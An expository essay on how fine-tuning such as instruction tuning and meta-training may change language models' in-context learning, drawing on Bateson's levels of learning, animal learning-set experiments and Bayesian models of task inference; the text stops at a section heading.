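# Instruction tuning and meta-training as changes to how language models learn in context

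## In-context learning and the training that follows pretraining

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, the text that a user supplies, without any change to the model. For example, if a prompt contains three film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabeled fourth, the model will usually supply the missing label. This ability comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which the model only predicts text. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. This further training makes models much easier to use, but it also changes how they use examples in a prompt, and not always for the better.

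### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model puts some probability on "chocolate", and the higher that probability, the better the prediction. To write text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

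The model calculates these probabilities using fixed numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion weights. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 375 billion and uses about 23 billion of them to compute each token.

Training means adjusting the model's weights. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the quantity to maximise as the sum over all positions t of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log of the probability that the model gave to each actual token xₜ after reading everything before it. The pretraining loss is the negative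 of this sum, averaged over tokens, so it falls as prediction improves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pretraining, and that other techniques mostly harness it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If asked to recommend a film, it may continue with a second request for a recommendation, since one request often follows another on a web forum. A base model can still do a lot if the prompt makes the desired answer the most likely continuation, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, understates its ability when it describes such a model as full of knowledge but able to "do almost nothing with it on command".

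### A prompt with and without demonstrations

Suppose someone is sorting film reviews and gives a model this text:

> Label each film review positive or negative.
>
> Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. Label: positive
>
> Review: Two hours of my life I will not get back. Label: negative
>
> Review: Handsomely shot, though I checked my watch twice. Label: negative
>
> Review: Good performances, but the ending drags. Label:

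The three finished reviews are demonstrations, which are worked pairs of input and output. A prompt with three of them is 3-shot, and "few-shot" covers any small number. With only the instruction and the last review, the prompt would be zero-shot. The first two demonstrations mostly show the format, because anyone who understands the instruction could have guessed their labels. The third shows that this labeller counts a mixed review as negative. The instruction doesn't specify this, and another labeller might well do the opposite.

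Few-shot prompting became a standard method with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model on over two dozen datasets without changing its weights, using as many demonstrations as fit in its 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another question set, it rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models grew, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models are better at learning from the prompt.

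It is less clear that the models had learned anything new. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage. A language model cannot tell from the passage alone that exactly one more word should follow, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues put the passages in a fill-in-the-blank format with several demonstrations, accuracy reached 86.4%, against 76.2% zero-shot. With a single demonstration it was 72.5%, lower than with none. The demonstrations showed the model what kind of answer to give, and it already had the knowledge to answer. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from scratch in the prompt or recognises one from pretraining.

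### Accuracy and negative log-likelihood

Accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right. Negative log-likelihood, which uses more of the model's output, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The best possible score is 0, when p is 1. The score rises to 0.69 when p is 0.5 and to 4.61 when p is 0.01. Pretraining minimises the same quantity, token by token, and it is often called "loss" in later results.

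The two measures can disagree. Here are two invented models on four film reviews, with the probability that each gives to the correct label:

| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Accuracy | Mean negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 75% | 0.61 |
| Confident model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 75% | 1.16 |

Both models classify three of the four reviews correctly. But the confident model puts almost no probability on the right answer when it errs, and that one review raises its average loss by more than its confidence on the other three lowers it. It would have had a lower average loss (0.69) if it had given each label a probability of one half every time. So a rise in loss with no fall in accuracy can mean that a model has become more confident without becoming right more often.

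Accuracy also depends on how researchers read off the answer. For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues chose the permitted answer with the highest probability, ignoring any probability on other text. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead let the model write its likeliest response and checked whether that was correct. A model that opens with "The review is" may be marked wrong under this method when it would have been marked right under the first. Negative log-likelihood also penalises a model for putting probability outside the permitted answers. For a written answer, the loss is summed over the tokens, so long texts have losses in the hundreds and only scores on the same texts are comparable. To measure learning from the prompt, Sorensen and colleagues computed the loss on each answer given the demonstrations before it, and averaged over different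 numbers of demonstrations.

### What stays in the prompt and what goes into the weights

The model retains what it picked up about the strict labeller only as long as the demonstrations are in the prompt. They affect the calculation as part of its input but don't change the weights, so the next user, starting from an empty prompt, gets a model unaffected by those demonstrations.

Fine-tuning is the other way to adapt a model. It resumes training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and the adjusted weights then apply to every later prompt. A model fine-tuned on ten thousand of the strict labeller's reviews will tend to label mixed reviews negative for every user, even without demonstrations. Fine-tuning was the usual approach when GPT-3 appeared, and Brown and colleagues noted two drawbacks. Each task needs a new set of thousands or more labelled examples, and the model may learn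 to rely on accidental features of those examples.

They also described training as an outer loop that slowly builds skills in the weights, and in-context learning as an inner loop that applies those skills to the text at hand. Fine-tuning therefore both stores a task and changes how the model reads demonstrations, including demonstrations of tasks it was not fine-tuned on.

### The stages of post-training

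Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives a simple account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describing one further stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Fully documented pipelines have more steps. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) produced their base models by pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continuing with 100 billion tokens of selected material (midtraining), and adding a short stage on long documents. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. For the 32-billion-weight model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

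The order of the stages after pretraining varies. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's developers trained the model on example answers, then had a larger model assess its text token by token, and then used reinforcement learning, with human preferences as one of several sources of reward. The K2-Horizon team started with reinforcement learning for its largest model and finished with example answers. It used preference pairs only briefly, to stop two of its smaller models from repeating themselves in loops.

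The term "base model" has become looser. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, and the K2-Horizon team did much the same. Recent base models have therefore been trained on plenty of text that resembles post-training data, even though the objective was still to predict the next token. Any comparison between a base model and its post-trained version is now between two degrees of exposure to instructions. GPT-3 in 2020 was a cleaner starting point for such comparisons.

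The kinds of fine-tuning that matter here differ in what the model reads and what the training scores.

**Instruction tuning** trains a model on many tasks, each written as a request with the desired answer. For example, the request might be "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by a review, and the answer "negative". The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens given the request, and the request's own tokens are not scored. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports this set-up for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo line. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and fewer tokens are scored. Early versions, such as Google's FLAN, rewrote public language datasets as instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts from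 OpenAI's customers and hired labellers, and the labellers wrote the answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes instruction tuning as drawing out and formatting abilities more than adding them.

**Preference tuning** compares whole answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank several outputs for the same prompt, trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and then adjusted the language model so that its outputs earned higher predicted rewards. For example, the model might produce both a curt reply and a clear explanation when asked why a review counts as negative. If labellers prefer the explanation, training makes similar answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) skips the reward model and trains on the preferences directly. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also scores the model's own outputs, but a program does the scoring, by running a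 test on the code or comparing the answer to a sum with the known result.

**Meta-training** keeps demonstrations in the training items. In *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), each item joins k + 1 examples of one task, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the last answer alone. One item might be the film-review prompt above with "negative" as the target, and the next might contain questions about paraphrases. Because the task keeps changing, the model does best by using the demonstrations to identify it. With k = 0 there are no demonstrations, and the method is ordinary fine-tuning on many tasks. Instruction tuning and meta-training overlap in practice, since some of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues' labellers wrote contained an instruction with several worked pairs. But the post-training stages of Olmo 3, K2-Horizon and Muse Glimmer do not include meta-training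 as a separate step.

Post-training has clearly made models more useful to their users. Labellers preferred the outputs of Ouyang and colleagues' largest model to those of GPT-3 in 71% of comparisons even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Sorensen and colleagues observe that models once needed demonstrations to perform tasks like sentiment classification reliably, and that instruction-following models have largely removed this need.

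Even a good model cannot infer from its training how this labeller classifies a mixed review such as "Good performances, but the ending drags", so the demonstrations have to provide that information. Fine-tuning might make a model better at using such information from a prompt, which is the aim of meta-training. It might also bias the model so strongly toward certain labels that three contrary examples hardly change its predictions. Either effect would change how the model learns as well as what it has learned, a kind of change that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called deutero-learning. The question is therefore how fine-tuning affects a model's later ability to adapt within a prompt.

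## Bateson's levels of learning and his test for learning to learn

Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, reprinted the 1942 paper in which he coined the word "deutero-learning". He wrote it as a comment on a paper by the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who wanted social planners to judge each act by the values implicit in it instead of as a means to a planned end. Bateson gave a psychological reason for doing this. If a regime trains children to spy on their parents, the children also form expectations about authority in general, and they carry these into situations that the planners never considered. He thought of such habits as by-products of ordinary learning and wanted to know how people acquire them.

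Psychologists already knew that experimental subjects improve with practice across similar tasks. For example, someone who has memorised several lists of nonsense syllables memorises the next list faster. Bateson defined two rates to describe this. The rate of proto-learning, or simple learning, is the slope of the curve that plots the percentage of correct responses against the number of trials within one experiment. Deutero-learning is the steepening of these curves over a series of similar experiments on the same subject. It can be drawn as its own curve by plotting the subject's score after a fixed number of trials in each experiment. Thomas (1999), in *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s*, reproduces imaginary data from the 1942 paper in which the subject gets 55% right after ten trials of the first experiment, 70% in the second and 80% in the third.

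The definition depends on the word "similar", which Bateson admitted was hard to define outside rote learning. He suggested calling two tasks similar whenever experience of one speeds up learning of the other. Practice on similar tasks then helps by definition, and he left experimenters to find out which tasks are similar, which he thought they would find almost impossible.

Thomas (2019), in *Learning to Learn*, traces the idea of learning to learn back at least to the 1890s, when it went by names such as "formal discipline", the theory that studying one subject improves the mind for others. Bateson did not claim to have discovered the idea. He mostly added a question about its content, asking what exactly people come to expect when they learn to learn.

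### Sorting learning by the errors it corrects

Bateson gave his fullest answer in "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication", an essay he wrote in 1964 and extended in 1971 with a part on Learning III. It builds on Russell and Whitehead's theory of logical types, in which no class can be a member of itself. The class of chairs, for example, is not a chair. Bateson thought that behavioural scientists often treated a class of acts as if it were one of the acts in it. If a rat investigates a strange object and gets hurt, it will avoid that object, but it will not explore less. Exploring is a class of acts whose purpose is to find out which objects are dangerous, so the painful discovery was a success. Reward and punishment can therefore control individual acts without controlling the class in the same way.

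Learning is a change in behaviour, and the way behaviour changes can also change. Physicists deal with this in motion by separating position, velocity and acceleration. Bateson wanted to separate levels of learning in a similar way. He assumed that all learning above the lowest level involves some trial and error, so he could sort learning by the kinds of error it corrects.

Suppose a teacher asks for the capital of Australia. A pupil who answers "Sydney" has chosen from the right set, Australian cities, but picked the wrong one. A pupil who answers "A" thinks the question is about capital letters, and so has chosen from the wrong set. If told that A is wrong, this pupil may just try another letter. Bateson also noticed a worse case, in which two sets overlap. A pupil who thinks that a capital is a country's largest city will get France right, and the teacher's approval will strengthen the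 mistake.

His levels follow from this:

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero learning | Nothing. The response is fixed, and trial and error does not correct it | A worker hears the factory whistle and knows that it is noon |
| Learning I | The choice made within an unchanged set of alternatives | A dog comes to salivate at a buzzer |
| Learning II | How Learning I proceeds, for instance through a change in the set of alternatives | A monkey needs fewer trials for each new problem |
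| Learning III | How Learning II proceeds, for instance through a change in the whole system of sets | A patient becomes readier to replace old habits of dealing with people |

Zero learning can be complex. It includes reflexes and soldered circuits, but also an animal that has finished learning a task and now gets it right nearly every time. It also includes the ideal player in John von Neumann's theory of games, who computes every move correctly and so has no errors to learn from. Learning I covers most of what psychologists studied as learning, including conditioning, rote memorising, getting used to a noise, and losing a response once the reward stops. Bateson also mentioned a Learning IV, but doubted that any adult organism achieves it.

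### Context, context markers and punctuation

A learner has to find out which set of alternatives applies. Bateson used "context" for everything that provides this information, which is narrower than the learner's surroundings. For the question about Australia, the fact that a geography lesson is under way is part of the context, but the color of the classroom walls is not. The concept only makes sense if contexts can recur, so that a learner can treat today's lesson as the same sort of situation as yesterday's.

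Bateson used the term "context markers" for signals that serve mainly to classify a situation. A laboratory dog, for example, knows what kind of session is coming when it feels the harness go on. An air-raid siren and a boxers' handshake are also markers. Markers can apply at more than one level. When Hamlet talks of suicide, his dead father and Ophelia form the context of the speech. The audience knows from the playbills, seats and curtain that they are watching a play, so they don't call the police. Often there is no marker, and the learner must work out the context from the events themselves.

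The learner must also decide where one episode ends and the next begins, which Bateson called punctuation. Two people, A and B, might act in the sequence a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on. The act a₂ could be a response to b₁, a reward for b₁ or the stimulus for b₂, and the sequence alone does not determine which. For example, a₁ might be a request to carry a suitcase. If both people take it as an order, b₁ as obedience and a₂ as approval, A dominates B. If they take it as a sign of weakness, b₁ as help and a₂ as thanks, A depends on B.

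Bateson believed that all Learning II consists of changes in punctuation and in the use of context markers. This is close to the definition by sets of alternatives, because the way an animal divides up events affects which alternatives it has. In Pavlov's experiments, food follows the buzzer after a fixed time whatever the dog does. In other experiments, the dog gets food only if it does something, such as lifting a leg. A dog that divides events into "buzzer, action, food" has a set of actions to choose among and test, while one that divides them into "buzzer, delay, food" has nothing to try.

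### A test that works in both directions

Bateson based his test for Learning II on this contrast. Learning II has occurred if experience with one kind of task makes an animal act as though the same kind of rule applies in a later task. The animal should need fewer trials than before if that expectation is right, and should take longer to learn if it is wrong. He thought that an animal with long Pavlovian experience might never begin the trial and error it needs when a reward depends on its actions.

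Spelled out for both histories, and with an untrained animal as the standard of comparison, the predictions are:

| Earlier experience | New task in which food follows the signal regardless | New task in which only the right action brings food |
|---|---|---|
| Many Pavlovian tasks | Faster | Slower, or never |
| Many tasks rewarding action | Slower | Faster |

In 1942, deutero-learning meant an increase in the speed of learning. The later definition, Learning II, also covers a decrease if a mistaken expectation causes it. The name "learning to learn" is therefore slightly misleading, because an animal can undergo Learning II and become worse at learning the task at hand.

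But a delay alone proves little, because an animal also learns slowly when it is sick or tired, or when training has damaged its general ability to learn. The evidence is convincing when the same history speeds up learning on one kind of task and slows it on another, since general damage would slow both. The experimenter must also change the stimuli and the correct responses. Otherwise the animal may only be repeating an answer it learned earlier, which would be Learning I.

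### Evidence from syllables, monkeys and reversals

Most of the experiments Bateson cited show the gain. In 1940, Clark Hull, a psychologist who built mathematical models of learning, had people memorise series of nonsense syllables. Every subject improved over successive sessions, approaching a limit that differed from person to person. Bateson argued that the improvement could not be Learning I, because remembering the old syllables would not help with a new series and might well interfere. The subjects must have been adapting to the kind of task Hull set. Thomas shows a similar result from 1937, in which 12 people needed fewer trials as they worked through 16 lists.

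Hull put these curves in an appendix because his model explained learning within a session but not the improvement between sessions. Bateson admired this restraint and concluded from it that no theory about one logical type can explain events of a higher type. But the failure of one model does not show that every model of simple learning must fail.

Harry Harlow's work with rhesus monkeys, published in 1949, is the best-known evidence. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, gives the numbers. The monkeys worked through 344 problems. Each problem had a new pair of objects, and the monkeys chose between them repeatedly, with only one of the two leading to a reward. The first choice was a guess, but its outcome showed which object to choose on the second trial. On the second trial of the first 8 problems, the monkeys were right 52% of the time, barely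 better than chance. Over the last 112 problems, they averaged more than 90%. They could not have done this by learning to favour, say, red objects, because a feature rewarded in one problem might not be rewarded in the next. Harlow called the acquired skill a learning set.

Early on, the monkeys often kept returning to an object they preferred, or tried the other object after a success, apparently to see what was there. The runs of repeated wrong choices shrank with training. In Bateson's terms, this suggests that the monkeys had stopped treating "the one I like" as a possible answer. That left two alternatives, this object or that one, and the first trial was enough to decide between them. Psychologists later called the strategy "win-stay, lose-shift".

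Many trials were not always enough for monkeys to form a learning set. In one study that Medin reviews, monkeys given 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects were no better at forming one than monkeys without that training. In another, monkeys that saw a new pair in every problem did better on later problems than monkeys that mostly saw repeated pairs. But the number of objects was not the only thing that mattered. Five monkeys did very well on new objects after training on every pairing of only four objects, with frequent reversals of which one was right.

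Harlow doubted that his monkeys remembered the individual problems they had solved, but later work suggests that they could have. Medin cites four monkeys that learned 72 pairs thoroughly and still chose correctly about 90% of the time after one to seven months. So a general skill can develop without replacing the memory of specific answers.

Medin also disputed the need for any complex abstraction. Reward sometimes made a monkey less likely to choose an object again, which is hard to explain if reward automatically strengthens a response. He proposed that monkeys learn to expect rewards, and that the feedback from those expectations carries over to similar problems. If he is right, a fairly ordinary learning process can produce Learning II. That would undermine Bateson's view that explanations cannot cross levels, but not his definition, which concerns what changes in the learner's behaviour.

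Reversal learning separates the first two levels clearly. An experimenter teaches an animal that stimulus X calls for response 1 and Y for response 2. Once the animal has mastered this, the experimenter swaps the two responses, and later swaps them back, repeatedly. An animal that takes as long over the tenth swap as over the first has only replaced one piece of Learning I with another each time. If it gets quicker, it has learned something about swapping. Medin reports that chimpanzees trained on repeated reversals of a single problem went on to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently from the second trial, so they had learned something that applied beyond the original pair.

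The evidence for the loss is weaker. Bateson cited "experimental neurosis", in which an animal learns to tell a circle from an ellipse and the experimenter then makes the shapes more alike until they are indistinguishable. The animal becomes severely disturbed. An untrained animal given signals of random meaning does not, and neither does a trained one without the familiar markers of the laboratory. Bateson concluded that the harness and the smell of the room led the animal to keep trying to discriminate when it could only guess. This shows that an expectation can do harm, but it does not measure a delay in learning.

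Two studies in Medin's review come closer, though neither was designed to test Bateson's idea. Before the main training, monkeys usually practise by moving single objects for a reward. In an unpublished study, Schrier and Harlow began each problem by presenting one object over the central food well, which the monkeys otherwise knew only from this practice. The monkeys learned almost nothing when that object was rewarded. The position of the well had apparently become a context marker for trials on which there was nothing to find out. In the other study, squirrel monkeys were slower to form a learning set after 3,000 preliminary trials in which half the trials were rewarded. Neither study compared matching and mismatching tasks after the same history, and Bateson cited no experiment that did.

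### The porpoise that had to do something new

Bateson's favourite example came from a marine park in Hawaii, where he studied porpoises in the 1960s. *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind* (Visser, 2003) identifies the animals as Malia and Hou. Malia learned by accident, and the head trainer, Karen Pryor, repeated the procedure with Hou as an experiment.

Malia already knew that the trainer's whistle meant fish. In a public demonstration of training, she raised her head, heard the whistle and got a fish. After three repetitions she left the stage. When she came back two hours later and raised her head, the trainer did not whistle, because showing the audience how training begins required a different behaviour. Eventually Malia flapped her tail, which Bateson describes as a common expression of annoyance, and the trainer rewarded that. In the third show, the trainer did not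 reward the tail flap.

Within each show, Malia's best policy was to repeat whatever had just brought the whistle, but this was bound to fail at the start of the next show. After 14 shows of this contradiction, she began to produce a range of new behaviours, including leaping upside down and swimming with her tail in the air.

Hou took about as long and found it harder. At the start of a session she would go through the behaviours that had earned fish before, then fall back on a fixed routine of circling and turning over. The trainers coaxed her into some new behaviours and gave her unearned fish, because they feared she would otherwise stop responding altogether. Bateson thought these gifts preserved her relationship with the trainer. Between two sessions (the 14th and 15th according to Bateson, the 15th and 16th according to Visser), she became visibly excited. In the later session she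 performed eight conspicuous behaviours. Bateson writes that nobody had ever seen four of them in the species, although other accounts credit Malia with the truly unfamiliar behaviours.

Hou's long delay is as informative as her breakthrough, and both fit Learning II. She was slow at first because she habitually chose from the set of things that had worked before, and past success made that set more attractive. Once she began choosing from things she had not yet done, she could meet the trainers' demand quickly.

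It is less clear that she had grasped a rule. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, re-examined the original 1969 report and questioned whether the trainers had reinforced novelty itself. Animals often vary their behaviour when an expected reward fails to come, and the trainers had also shaped some of Hou's behaviours directly. However, Visser notes that both porpoises stayed inventive afterwards, opening gates and sliding out of the water to get attention. A burst of frustration at a missing reward would not explain this. A later project, *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins*, used a more direct criterion with 12 dolphins, giving larger rewards the more a behaviour differed from those on earlier trials.

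### Why habits of expectation persist

Bateson thought that Learning II from early childhood was almost impossible to eradicate. Part of his explanation is that a habit saves effort because its owner does not re-examine the assumption behind it each time. This also makes the habit rigid, but it works as long as the assumption stays true. He compared this with breathing. People nearly always have air around their noses, so a fixed reflex can control their breathing. A porpoise has air at its blowhole only some of the time, so it needs more flexible control.

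Habits of expectation also confirm themselves. Someone who sees life as a series of problems to solve will respond to failure by trying something else, and no number of failures will count against his view that he should keep trying. A magician whose spell fails can likewise go on believing in magic. The effect is stronger in dealings with other people, because they react. A patient who expects his therapist to behave like his father acts in ways that push the therapist to do so.

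Animals rewarded only occasionally learn more slowly than animals rewarded for every correct response, but they persist for much longer after the rewards end. Like a gambler at a slot machine, they have learned that a missing reward does not mean a wrong response, which was true until the experimenter stopped the rewards.

Bateson goes too far when he says that a way of punctuating events is neither true nor false, like a picture seen in an inkblot. His own test requires an animal to be right or wrong about the kind of task it faces. A dog that waits for food when it ought to lift its leg has made a factual mistake. The better point is that the dog can't discover its mistake because it never lifts its leg. If so, a habit should last only as long as the learner's behaviour hides the evidence against it, and a trainer who controls the situation should be able to break it. Pryor did so with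 Hou in about 15 sessions.

### When replacing a habit is not Learning III

Bateson did not count every such change of habit as Learning III. He reasoned by analogy with reversal learning, where an animal can switch from one response to another without getting better at switching. A person can likewise switch from one general expectation to another. Suppose a patient spends two years in therapy giving up the belief that everyone is hostile, and comes to believe that everyone needs his help. If the new belief takes another two years to change, he has replaced one product of Learning II with another. He has begun to show Learning III if later beliefs of this kind become easier and easier to change.

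Bateson regarded even simple replacement as a considerable achievement for a therapist. He described several ways to do it, such as getting patients to act in ways that conflict with their assumptions, or showing them that two of their assumptions contradict each other. He thought Learning III was rare in people, probably absent in other mammals, and sometimes dangerous. People's habits of expectation make up much of what they call their character, so someone who could change those habits freely would have a much weaker sense of self. He looked for examples of Learning III in religious conversion and psychotherapy, and warned that some people who attempt it become psychotic.

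The porpoise Hou does not qualify, because it made only one replacement, giving up "repeat what worked" for "do something new". Bateson then suggested a stricter rule, under which trainers would reward only one type of new behaviour in a session. According to Visser, Hou needed at least as many sessions to learn this rule as the previous one, and showed more frustration. One further rule is too little evidence to settle the matter, but there is no sign that the first change made the second easier.

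Learning III is the least testable part of Bateson's scheme. His list of what would count includes both forming new habits more readily and learning to limit them, so either an increase or a decrease in Learning II could qualify, a paradox he noticed himself. Thomas calls the idea's implications "mind-boggling" and is still waiting for someone to work out how to study it. The only usable criterion in the essay is the comparison of successive replacements, which requires at least two replacements and preferably many more.

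### Doubts about the ladder

Bateson ended the essay with doubts about its central image, an unbranched ladder of types. The claim that Learning III relates to Learning II as Learning II relates to Learning I concerns several levels at once and does not belong to any of them. He took the essay, which consists entirely of such claims, as proof that the ladder must branch. He suspected that some learning, perhaps including art, also concerns the relation between levels. He could not say whether Learning III might affect Learning I without going through Learning II.

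The logic may not carry over to animals very well, either. Russell and Whitehead's theory deals with distinct symbols, such as the word "walk". A dog may instead tell that a walk is coming from its owner's brisk movements, or from the leash, which is itself part of a walk. Here the label shades into the thing it labels, and Bateson admitted that no formal theory covered such signals.

An animal's failure to show Learning II may reflect the test more than the animal's ability, which is a reason to be cautious about claims like Bateson's, who supposed that flatworms probably stop at Learning I. Attempts to rank animals by their learning sets illustrate the problem. Thomas describes a 1965 comparison on visual problems in which a rhesus monkey reached 85% correct on the second trial after 400 problems, while a rat reached only 60% after 1,800. When Thomas and a colleague let three rats pick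 out the odd one of three balls by smell, the rats averaged 87% on the second trial of problems 16 to 30, where guessing would give about 33%.

Visser criticises later writers on management and organisations for treating deutero-learning as a property of individual minds. Bateson used the term to describe what happens between a learner and someone or something else. Nobody is dependent or fatalistic in isolation, so a full description of the habit has to include the kind of exchange in which a person would acquire it. Visser accepts Bateson's levels but observes that Bateson put theory first and used data to illustrate his concepts, not to prove them. The porpoise is one such illustration. Harlow's experiments support the idea of deutero-learning better, at least when the learner's expectation is right.

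The notion of a set of alternatives also fits poorly with Bateson's test. An option is either in a set or outside it, but the test mostly predicts delayed learning. If the right action were outside the set an animal considers, the animal would never find it by practicing within that set. An animal that eventually finds the action, after more trials than usual, must have given it some small chance from the start.

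## The set of alternatives described as a probability over tasks

When a learner's alternatives are described with probabilities, an option outside the set has probability zero, and an option the learner neglects but has not ruled out has a low probability that evidence can raise. A language model reading demonstrations can be described the same way, and this description separates several things that fine-tuning might change.

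### Inferring a hidden task

Take the prompt with the strict labeller's film reviews. The model has to predict a label y for a new review x, given the demonstrations D. It cannot be sure which task t the labeller has in mind. Perhaps "negative" means mostly critical, or perhaps it means any criticism at all. A model that kept both possibilities open, and weighted each by its probability, would predict

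p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D)

Here p(y | x, t) is the probability of the label if the task is t, and p(t | D) is the probability that the task is t, given the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, p(t | D) is proportional to p(t) · p(D | t). The term p(t) is the task prior, the probability of the task before any demonstrations, and p(D | t) is the probability that this task would produce these demonstrations. (The new review can also hint at the task, which this version of the formula ignores.)

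Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain why a model that only learned to predict text would infer tasks. They argue that documents have hidden properties that help with prediction. For example, an online biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that identifies a text as a biography will predict the next sentence better. The model can use the same kind of inference to continue "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

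Prompts don't look like ordinary documents. A prompt might follow "German" with the name of Mahatma Gandhi, whereas a biography might follow it with an occupation. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still work in a simplified world where hidden Markov models generate all the text. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each, and the hidden "concept" sets the probability of each move. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one scales as exp(n · r), where r is the average log of the probability the wrong concept gives a demonstration divided by the probability the right one gives it. If the concepts' predictions differ enough to outweigh the error from the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, r is negative and the wrong concept's weight shrinks towards zero. Longer demonstrations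 help because they contain more tokens on which the concepts can differ.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the model has fitted its pretraining text exactly and that the family of concepts already includes the right one, with a prior above zero. Under these assumptions, demonstrations select a concept that the model already has. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the proof does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of the kind the proof describes, and the networks learned in context. They also reproduced some oddities of large models. The order of the demonstrations affected accuracy, and zero-shot prompts sometimes beat few-shot ones, much as GPT-3 did better on LAMBADA with no demonstrations than with one.

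### Learning the space of hypotheses

The hidden-task formula takes the prior as given, while Learning II concerns how the prior changes. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) treated this problem mathematically long before large language models existed. In the standard theory of machine learning, a learner picks the function that best fits its examples from a hypothesis space, which is a set of functions from inputs to outputs. No amount of data will help if the space contains no good function, and a few examples cannot narrow the space down if it is too large. Human experts usually chose the space.

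Baxter's learner is given a family of hypothesis spaces and many tasks from a common "environment", and it searches for a space that contains good solutions to most of the tasks. Choosing a function from a fixed space corresponds to Bateson's Learning I, and choosing the space corresponds to Learning II.

Baxter proved that training on many tasks can reduce the number of examples each task needs. For neural networks that share a set of features, this number is at most proportional to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a learner would need if it already had the right features, and b measures how complex the possible features are. If a were 20 and b were 10,000, then, ignoring constants, a learner would need at most about 10,000 examples for a single task, or about 30 per task for a thousand tasks.

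A space that works on enough training tasks will probably also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment. In one experiment that Baxter cites, a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked unchanged for learning 2,600 others. Baxter insisted on testing with new tasks because a learner that adjusts its bias to do better on a fixed set of tasks is only doing ordinary learning in a richer space. By this standard, higher scores on the tasks in a fine-tuning mixture do not show that a model has become a better learner. The guarantee applies only to tasks from the same environment, so it does not cover the mismatched tasks in Bateson's two-way test.

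In Baxter's model, a hypothesis is either in the hypothesis space or outside it. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) instead uses probabilities at every level. In an example it takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each bag is either all black or all white. A single black marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is black. The belief that bags are uniform in color is an overhypothesis, meaning abstract knowledge that sets up the hypotheses one level below it.

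The bottom level of their model describes the colors in each bag. The level above has two quantities, β for the mix of colors across all bags and α for how mixed each bag tends to be. If β is the overall share of black marbles, then after one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is (αβ + 1)/(α + 1). If each earlier bag held a single color and half the bags were black, so that α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, one black marble raises the probability of black from 50% to 95%. If earlier bags were all mixed, with α at 10 and β at 0.25, one black marble raises it only from 25% to 32%.

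People reason similarly. In an earlier study that Kemp and colleagues modelled, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but estimated that far fewer were obese.

Experience with old bags therefore changes both the learner's starting guess and how far a single observation moves that guess. It adds no hypotheses, since every mix of colors was possible from the start. Kemp and colleagues note that "hypothesis space" can mean everything a learner could come to believe after any possible experience, or only what it currently entertains. Bateson's set of alternatives must be the second kind, because his sets change with experience.

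### Three changes that fine-tuning could make

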